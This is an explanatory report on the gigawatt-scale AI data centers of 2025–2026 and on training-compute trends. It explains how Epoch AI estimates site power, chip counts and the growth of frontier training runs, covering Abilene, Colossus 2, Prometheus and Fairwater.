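# Gigawatt-scale AI clusters of 2025–2026 and the training runs they make possible

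## Training compute and the four-to-five-times trend

A gigawatt-scale AI data center is a campus of buildings full of specialised chips that draws about as much electricity as a million American homes. Several companies built sites of roughly this size in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI uses the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses Project Rainier, a campus that Amazon built in Indiana. Meta has Prometheus, and xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, has Colossus 2. The companies need these sites partly to run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference, and partly to develop new models. A training run uses more chips at once than any other part of development, with tens or hundreds of thousands of them working for weeks or months on a single model.

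The size of a training run has so far been a good guide to what the resulting model can do. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated that increases in scale accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade, and that the training compute of the largest runs was growing four to five times a year. That rate came into doubt in 2025, but the new sites could restore it.

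### What training compute counts

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip or site performs each second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used in its final training run, excluding the experiments that precede it.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL makes up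 most of what the industry now means by "post-training". In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives a simplified account in which a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then applies methods such as RL to draw out abilities already latent in the model.

For pretraining, a short rule gives the compute to a good approximation:

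C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and running back through the model to work out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6×10^24 FLOP. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these N counts only the parameters in use. RL needs a separate count, because every token of every attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter before any learning takes place.

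Developers of closed models seldom publish N or D, but outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. For GPT-4, the standard example, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. These figures appear in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer. An A100 peaks at about 3.1×10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so that many chips could perform at most about 6×10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about a third.

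When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, and applies it to the closed model's score. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as five. That error is tolerable for placing a model on a chart that spans many powers of ten, but much less so for deciding whether one model took more compute than its predecessor.

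### How Epoch fits the trend

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. The fit includes only language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Growth at a constant rate forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, so the slope of the line fitted to these models gives the growth rate.

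Over three years, the interval of 4x to 6x growth per year compounds to a much wider range, from 64 to 216 times the starting compute.

The "four to five times" figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024. Among models that ranked in the top ten of their day, it grew about 4.2x a year after 2018. Language models started from a low base and grew faster, at 9.5x a year from 2017. After they caught up with the largest systems in the rest of AI, around mid-2020, growth for the ten largest language models slowed to about 5x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Some of these results depend on judgment calls. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of training compute in simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3x.

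Epoch also checked the rate by projecting from GPT-3, which took 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020, to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of 4x a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP and growth of 5x gives 3×10^25, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 falls between them. This test is weaker than it seems because the data used to estimate the growth rate already included GPT-4. When Epoch used only models from before GPT-3, it got rates from about 3x to 7x a year, so a forecast made in 2020 could have been correct about GPT-4 but would have been imprecise.

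Most of the growth has come from higher spending. On Epoch's dashboard, the cost of training rises 3.5x a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5x a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give roughly the 5x of the trend. The trend therefore largely reflects what companies have been willing and able to pay for, and no physical regularity would sustain it if they stopped.

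### GPT-5 and the case for a slowdown

OpenAI had used about a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. By that pattern, GPT-5 should have needed 10^27 FLOP or more. When it came out in August 2025, Epoch concluded that it had probably taken less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier to a disappointed reception.

The expectation that GPT-5 would use a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-4 exceeded the trend from the start. The two models were released 29 months apart, and at 5x a year compute grows about 49-fold in that time. A hundredfold increase would have required 6.7x a year, above the top of Epoch's interval. But GPT-5 used less compute than any estimate of the trend would predict, and whether that shortfall was temporary depends partly on its causes.

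Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to RL. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it. Around September 2024, they found ways of applying RL that produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. By Epoch's rough estimate, the new methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and still reach the same performance. In Epoch's example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that would otherwise have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

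That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size and get an even better one. Epoch attributes this to time pressure. RL on a large model needs many trial runs, each slower and more expensive than on a small one, and it needs carefully made tasks, which OpenAI did not yet have enough of. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023.

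Chips were also scarce. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to set aside about half its hardware for three months while also needing it to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You called the idea "pretty irresponsible".

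On this account, the pause had to end fairly soon. A post-training budget that starts at 1% of pretraining can at first grow very fast without adding much to the total. In one estimate that Epoch AI cites, it grows tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would equal the pretraining budget after eight months. From then on, scaling up RL takes as much compute as scaling up anything else, and a developer has to enlarge the whole run to make progress. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5 and the old growth rate to return, "though perhaps not for long". It allowed that shortages of good text or of RL tasks might prevent this. It also noted that when a company uses a large model to write training data for a small one, nobody has settled whether the small model's compute should include the large one's. Josh You was more cautious about dates and expected no new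 pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

### Grok 4 and the 4x line

The argument about GPT-5 concerns the best models, whereas Epoch AI's trend tracks the largest, and in 2025 these were different models. Epoch estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. xAI trained on a far larger scale during that period. Epoch lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 followed in July at about 5×10^26.

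The table sets Epoch's estimates beside a line that starts at GPT-4 and rises 4x a year. The last column is arithmetic.

| Model | Developer | Release | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | 4x line at that date (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 3.0×10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | 3.0×10^26 |
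| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 (speculative) | 4.2×10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5×10^26 | 5.3×10^26 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | no figure; probably below GPT-4.5 | 6.0×10^26 |

Grok 4 lies almost exactly on the 4x-a-year line, so the largest known training run was still keeping pace with that rate in July 2025. It fell short of 5x a year, which would have required about 9×10^26 FLOP. The match with 4x is uncertain because it depends on Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 works out at 3.9x a year, but it would be 5.2x if that estimate were double the true figure and 2.9x if it were half.

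For 2025, the trend also depends on one company, xAI. The compute estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 models are well below the trend line, and xAI's Grok 4 used hardly more compute than Grok 3 had five months earlier.

The GPT-4.5 figure of 6.4×10^25 FLOP is especially doubtful. Epoch marks it as low-precision and appears to have inferred it from benchmark scores. Yet in its article on GPT-5, Epoch guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. If the two companies paid similar prices for compute, GPT-4.5 would have taken several times more compute than the listed figure. The judgement that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 holds with either figure, and is if anything safer with the higher one, but the upper limit this sets on GPT-5's compute is uncertain by a factor of several.

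### The missing data after early 2025

The table cannot be extended into 2026 because the data are missing. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP still included nothing newer than mid-2025. For several closed models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no compute figure, only a judgement that they passed the threshold. In September 2026, Epoch still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

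Secrecy is only part of the reason that closed models' training compute is hard to estimate. Epoch's fallback was to infer compute from benchmark scores, which assumes a stable relation between training compute and performance. Reasoning models break that relation because they also gain from the computation they perform while answering, so Epoch declined to apply the method to them. It lost its main way to estimate closed models' training compute at about the time when nearly every leading closed model became a reasoning model.

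A search in late November 2026 found no training compute estimate from Epoch or a developer for any closed model of that year, including the GPT-6 models in Epoch's forecast, though it may have missed one. Outsiders do guess at training compute from the number of chips a company holds, but they have to assume how many of those chips the company used for one run.

The public record therefore does not show whether growth slowed after mid-2025, because the known runs give only a minimum size for the largest run. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would have reached about 3.4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026. If no run had exceeded Grok 4's, the largest would have been about one-seventh of that size. If a company had trained a model of that size without disclosing it, growth would not have slowed. The 5x a year on Epoch's dashboard does not settle the question, since the largest run behind it is still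 a model from July 2025, as far as Epoch's public lists show. The fit also includes only models that rank among the five largest to date, so a year of smaller models would leave a gap in the data but barely lower the trend line.

One piece of indirect evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published a chart of the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly each model predicts the next token in a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that since about February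 2026 the loss has fallen seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

This is consistent with a pause in pretraining followed by a return to larger runs, but does not establish that this happened, because better architectures and better data also lower loss. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" without saying how much each contributed, and it disclosed no FLOP figures.

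Because the record of past runs is so thin, it is more informative to examine what the hardware, which is hard to hide, could do. The hardware data also give reason to doubt that the trend will hold. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, more slowly than the 5x of the training trend. For both rates to hold, the largest run must use a share of that capacity that grows by half every year. A gigawatt site makes this easier because it puts many fast chips in one place under one company's control, but the same chips can also serve customers, run experiments or train several smaller models. Whether the largest runs return to growth of four to five times a year therefore depends on how much computation these sites can deliver and whether their owners use it for single runs.

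## How the size of an AI data center is estimated

The owners of gigawatt sites rarely publish how many chips they have installed, so most public figures are estimates by outsiders. The most detailed come from Epoch AI's database, which covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. The database counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one site if they are within about 10 km of each other, whether or not a network joins them into one machine.

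### From satellite images to megawatts

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database, and then look for it in satellite images. From above, an AI data center looks like a warehouse but is recognizable by its rows of cooling units with fans on top, its rows of diesel backup generators, and the substation that connects it to the grid. For one Amazon project, the researchers knew only which Mississippi county it was in, so they searched the county for freshly cleared land and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with Amazon's in Indiana.

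Analysts date the construction by comparing images taken over time. Free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear the land, and commercial images with a resolution of 30 cm or finer show how many fans each cooling unit has. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* cites neatly parked cars beside Building 1 as part of its evidence that the building was running in September 2025, when trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2.

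Permits and company statements provide information that photographs don't. American builders need air-quality permits for diesel generators and gas turbines, and the applications list the machines and their capacity, often with blueprints. Backup generator capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it increasingly covers only part of that demand, so estimates based on it can be too low.

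The cooling equipment gives the first estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity that computers draw turns into heat, and the cooling system has to be large enough to remove it:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing hardware can draw. The cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is divided by a factor that accounts for this extra heat to estimate IT power. Epoch AI fitted curves to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its number of fans, their diameter and its floor area. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

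The method depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside.

A known chip count is harder to get but gives a more reliable answer:

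IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking in its server, and the factor of 1.14 accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers. If the chip count is missing, the researchers infer the most likely chip from the company's recent purchases, then divide the IT power by that chip's server power and by 1.14.

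### What "one gigawatt" can mean

Facility power is IT power plus the power used for cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power at peak is called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large fleets of data centers) and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is better evidence for a site. One gigawatt of facility power therefore supports about 830 MW of computing hardware at a hyperscaler and 710 MW elsewhere. Published PUE figures are usually lower because they are annual averages, whereas peak PUE allows for the hottest days.

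Both figures describe capacity. Actual draw is lower, typically 60–80% of capacity on average according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

Abilene is a gigawatt site only when measured by facility power, which is about 1.18 GW. Its IT power is 824 MW, and at 60–80% of facility power it would draw 0.7 to 0.94 GW on average. Cleanview, another tracker of data centers, lists the same campus at about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI gives sites in facility power in *OpenAI Stargate* but uses IT power in its ranking.

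"Capacity" can also refer to the power a site can generate, or to its total power, including power not used for AI. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that Colossus 2 has 89 gas turbines that can generate about 2.5 GW, far more than the computers there can use. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis estimates Google's sites in Columbus, Ohio, at more than a gigawatt, with only about half of that for AI.

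A data center's announced size can be far higher than outside estimates. On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced Colossus 2 as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", in a post reproduced in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Satellite images showed cooling for about 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that 239 MW of IT power was in operation.

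### The H100-equivalent

Megawatts alone do not determine computing speed, because some chips do more arithmetic per watt than others. Epoch AI therefore also expresses a site's size in H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100 chip:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979×10^15

The divisor, 1,979 teraFLOP/s, is the H100's peak speed without sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that speed because it assumes sparsity. Epoch's researchers halve Nvidia's figure because they believe most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

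Which of two data centers ranks as larger can depend on the unit. New Carlisle, the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW versus 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e versus 1.02 million), because its Trainium chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

H100e doesn't account for memory or networking. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it over 40% faster, which matters for large models. Eight buildings with no fast links between them count the same as one cluster with the same chips. The unit also measures peak speed, and training uses only part of that.

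### Abilene from megawatts to chips

Abilene is one of the best-documented sites. Crusoe, the company that built it, reported 103 MW of IT power per building. On 10 September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings with 618 MW, or 75% of the total, which also works out to 103 MW per building. Eight buildings at 103 MW make the 824 MW in Epoch AI's entry for the site.

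Epoch AI estimated facility power at 147 MW per building, from six sources that ranged from 139 to 190 MW. This is 1.43 times the IT power, close to the default ratio of 1.4.

The chip counts are based on Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database. It lists 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips, 100,800 for each pair of buildings starting with Building 3. The rest of the site's H100e corresponds to another 100,800 of the older B200 chips. The B200 count and facility power in the table are calculated from these figures.

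| Buildings | Chip | Number of chips | H100e | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | B200 | 100,800 | 255,000 | 206 MW | 294 MW |
| 3–8 | B300 | 302,400 | 764,000 | 618 MW | 882 MW |
| Whole site | | 403,200 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW |

Both chip types have the same peak 8-bit speed, so each chip counts as about 2.53 H100e. The whole site could perform about 2×10^21 8-bit operations per second.

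Chip names can cause errors in this calculation. Strictly, a GB200 is a package containing two B200 chips, but companies that say "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 B200s, so a literal reading would double the estimated number of chips. The equal numbers of chips per building are also open to question. SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing gave 220 MW of "compute power" for a cluster of 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, or 2 kW per chip. If Abilene's servers draw as much power per chip, a 103 MW building holds about 45,000 B300s rather than 50,400.

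The estimate for the last two buildings, a quarter of the total, is an extrapolation. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly the way Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch's researchers estimated that Building 3 had taken seven months from that stage to begin operating, so they expected Building 8 to be complete in early November. Oracle had given no date. Its statement supports about 764,000 H100e, and the remaining 255,000 are likely but unconfirmed.

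### How large the errors are

An estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI. For sites that have held the record for computing capacity, Epoch AI expects its compute figures to be within a factor of 1.3 and its dates within three months, also 80% of the time. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. Compute is often derived from power, but its margin is narrower for the record-holders because they attract more research and some of their owners disclose chip counts. Abilene has never held the record, so the factor of 1.5 applies, which gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 million H100e.

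The researchers set these margins partly by judgment. Where they had another figure to compare with, their cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but they had tuned the model on some of the same data. Product specifications alone would allow errors of a factor of two.

Some later revisions have been larger than the margins allow. Epoch AI put the capacity of Meta's Prometheus at about 760,000 H100e in May, but by October its *Meta Prometheus* gave only 536,000. The two figures differ by a factor of 1.4, more than the 1.3 allowed. A working site does not normally shrink by 30%, so most of that change was probably a correction. At the end of November the database showed 770,000. A revision at Abilene stayed within the margin. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the expected opening of the last two buildings moved from July to November, and the margin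 for such a site is six months.

Errors of this size are tolerable when estimating training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, an error of a factor of 1.3 equals a little over two months of growth, and a factor of 1.5 equals about three and a half months.

### The revision of Colossus 2 in November 2026

From the summer until at least 27 November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100e. By 30 November it had raised the estimate to 1,246 MW and 1.48 million H100e, which moved Colossus 2 past New Carlisle to first place by power. Epoch AI gave no reason for the change, but how it arrived at the old estimate suggests one.

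Epoch AI based its 946 MW estimate on SpaceX's listing document, which gave 210 MW of compute power for a first cluster of chips, 220 MW for a second and "over 400" for a planned expansion of "at least" 220,000 more chips. Epoch AI took compute power to mean server power, added the three figures to get 830 MW, and multiplied by 1.14. Cooling equipment and turbines visible in June supported a figure of about that size. The estimate was cautious because SpaceX gave only a minimum for the expansion, the largest part.

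SpaceX later gave higher figures than Epoch's estimates. By the end of June, according to Heffernan in *SpaceX*, the company was reporting 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw", meaning installed chips multiplied by their power draw. Epoch's figures for Colossus 1 and 2 totaled 1,286 MW. On 25 September Musk said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips, while Epoch's estimate was based on 440,000. He said another 220,000 would be fully operational within a week.

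At 2.53 H100e per chip, the November figure corresponds to about 584,000 chips, slightly more than Musk's September count and far fewer than the 770,000 he promised for early October. The revision most likely added mainly hardware that was already in place by September. It could instead reflect the partial opening of a third building, which the researchers had expected to bring the site to 1,531 MW in early 2027.

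A new grid connection is a less convincing cause, although the timing fits. It adds no chips, and the turbines on site could already generate more power than the computers needed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power utility, connected the site in late November, and Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt of power (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). The utility did not confirm his figure. Skidmore also notes that nobody outside the company knows how much of its hardware around Memphis is running and how much is installed but still without power.

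## The Nvidia sites: Abilene, Colossus 2, Prometheus and Fairwater

Four of the five largest known AI data centers run on Nvidia chips. The other, New Carlisle, uses Amazon's Trainium. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the four Nvidia sites as of the end of November 2026, with the date from which each figure applies.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | Nvidia chips | IT power and H100e now | Projected IT power and H100e |
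|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | xAI, Cursor, Anthropic, Reflection AI | B200, B300 | 1,246 MW; 1,475,000 (late November 2026) | 1,531 MW; 1,824,000 (February 2027) |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | B200, B300 | 824 MW; 1,019,000 (1 November 2026) | no further growth |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | B300 | 676 MW; 770,000 (30 November 2026) | 1,022 MW; 1,164,000 (July 2028) |
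| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (both likely) | B200 | 636 MW; 769,000 (14 June 2026) | no further growth |

Some of the current figures are less certain than others. The last quarter of Abilene's capacity is an extrapolation that Oracle has not confirmed. At Prometheus, Epoch AI last observed 471 MW in operation, on 31 August. The rise to 676 MW assumes that two gas power plants reached full operation by the end of November.

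### Abilene

Land clearing at Abilene began at the end of May 2024. By Epoch AI's timeline, Building 1 was running by late September 2025 and Building 2 by late December. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in satellite images from 24 March 2026, but a month later Oracle still reported only 200 MW in operation, and Epoch AI dates their start to late May. Buildings 5 and 6 were ready by 10 September, and the last two probably followed around 1 November. If so, the site quadrupled in size between January and November 2026.

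Crusoe builds the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the computing hardware, and OpenAI is the only user. Most of the electricity comes from the regional grid, which includes nearby wind farms. The campus also has a 350 MW gas plant that could cover about 30% of its facility power. Oracle has described the plant as a backup, but on a visit in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We're burning gas to run this data center," according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026).

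In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to about 2.1 GW of facility power. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* adds that financing talks had failed and that winter weather had disrupted the site's liquid cooling for several days. Power for the new buildings was also about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell chips (B200 and B300) already at Abilene, so the new buildings would have opened with outdated hardware.

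Microsoft instead took the expansion, two buildings and a 900 MW power plant next to OpenAI's campus. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that it will have 672 MW of IT power and 1.48 million H100e from Rubin chips, and that the first building will open in September 2027. Crusoe plans to switch on the power in mid-2027, according to Converge Digest. OpenAI has only the original eight buildings, though news reports often add the two campuses together.

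### Colossus 2 and its tenants

Colossus 2 went from land clearing to its first 239 MW in under eight months, from the end of February to mid-October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that capacity had doubled to 490 MW by early April 2026 and almost doubled again, to 946 MW, by mid-June. Musk had announced the site as a gigawatt cluster in January 2026 and said it would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026).

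The site could grow this fast because SpaceX generated its own power instead of waiting for the grid. According to Cleanview, the company bought a former power plant site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it runs gas turbines and sends the electricity to the data center over its own lines. In February 2026, a group of environmental and civil rights organisations, including the NAACP, gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines they said had no permits. SpaceX later obtained a permit for 41 turbines totalling 1.2 GW, and Mississippi regulators upheld it in November. Skidmore also reports that the company agreed in July to remove 69 turbines within a year as it builds a permanent 1.2 GW plant. The site will therefore depend on the permanent plant and its new grid connection from mid-2027, and a delay to either could leave some of the chips without power.

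SpaceX rents some of this hardware to Anthropic instead of keeping it all for xAI. Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis site, since May 2026 and part of Colossus 2 since June. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the older site at 340 MW and 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price for both rentals at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

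Colossus 1 combines Blackwell chips with older H100s and H200s, which makes it inefficient for training Grok. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* gives this as Musk's reason for renting it out, and reports that Anthropic uses it for inference. Colossus 2 has only Blackwells, so that reason does not apply there, and SpaceX rents out its capacity because doing so makes money. SpaceX's AI business earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting out computing capacity, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

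Colossus 2 is also used by Cursor, a programming-tool maker that SpaceX has since bought, and Reflection AI, another model developer. Google also rents chips from SpaceX. Heffernan, relying on press reports, writes that Google is renting about 110,000 chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month and that Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. At Google's price per chip, Reflection AI's payment would cover about 18,000 chips. If Google's chips are all at Colossus 2, which is not certain, they make up almost a fifth of the roughly 584,000 there. Anthropic's share is not public, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the site xAI has left for training Grok.

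SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of computing capacity across all its sites as of 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Epoch AI's late-November estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 add up to 1.586 GW. The two figures are reasonably close, given that SpaceX probably counts installed chips whether or not they have power.

Musk has announced two more sites in Southaven, called Gun Range and Spam, with about 420,000 chips between them. Gun Range, for training, and Spam, for inference, were due to open in late November and December. With them, Musk expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.2 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, ServerNews reports. That would be about 3 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's current estimate, but Musk's earlier dates for this site are a reason to expect a delay. SpaceX as a whole aims for about 3 GW by the end of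 2026 and another 10 GW in 2027. *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, by the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, calls the second target "a massive ask" because of the land, power and chips it needs.

### Prometheus

Prometheus is a collection of data centers spread along the full length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Meta uses its own conventional buildings, others leased from the data center companies QTS and Vantage, and rows of weatherproof tents. SemiAnalysis, cited by ITPro, saw the mix of owned and leased buildings as a way for Meta to expand faster. Meta owns the chips, which Epoch AI believes are B300s, and is the only user.

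The approach worked at first, and capacity rose from 76 MW in mid-October 2025 to 368 MW in January 2026. It then stopped growing for more than seven months. Several of the tents looked structurally complete by May, but the new gas plants that were to power them from next door were not ready.

An infrared drone video taken on 31 August gave the first sign that the tents had started up. According to Epoch AI, it showed turbines with about 69% of the first plant's 200 MW capacity running, and heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside the plant. In early September, a second plant had all its turbines in place but none running. Meta's documents give dates for the two plants that range from the third quarter to late 2026, and Epoch AI used the end of November for both in its figure of 676 MW. Six of the tents depend on the second plant, so a delay there would delay them too.

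Three leased buildings should open between January and July 2027 and bring the site to 868 MW. The last six tents depend on a third gas plant, which is not due until mid-2028.

### Fairwater Atlanta

QTS built Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta. Microsoft leases it and owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the first two buildings were running by 14 October 2025 with 321 MW, about a month before Microsoft announced the opening. Two more buildings followed in June 2026 and doubled that. Construction has started on another two shells on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them and leaves them out of its projection.

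The site runs on grid power without backup generators, which is unusual for a data center. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta*, Microsoft says it gets 99.99% availability for the price of 99.9%. That means less than an hour without power a year, instead of almost nine. Software, on-chip controls and on-site energy storage even out the sudden changes in power demand that AI workloads cause.

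Epoch AI lists both Microsoft and OpenAI as likely users of the Atlanta site. If OpenAI does train there, it has access to two sites of this class, Abilene and Atlanta, with a combined 1.8 million H100e or so. Microsoft also plans to connect Atlanta to its other data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025).

### The forecasts of November 2025

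All four sites fell behind the dates Epoch AI gave a year earlier. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, Fairwater Atlanta in March (a borderline case), Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. The current estimates are in IT power, so comparing them with these forecasts requires adding the overhead back.

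Colossus 2 reached 1 GW about four months later than Epoch AI had forecast. Assuming the usual factor of 1.4 for overhead, its facility power was just under 700 MW in early April and about 1.3 GW in mid-June. Any factor from 1.06 to 2 would also put the 1 GW crossing between those dates. Epoch AI's forecast of the site's size has been more accurate. It expected 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its latest estimate is 1.475 million.

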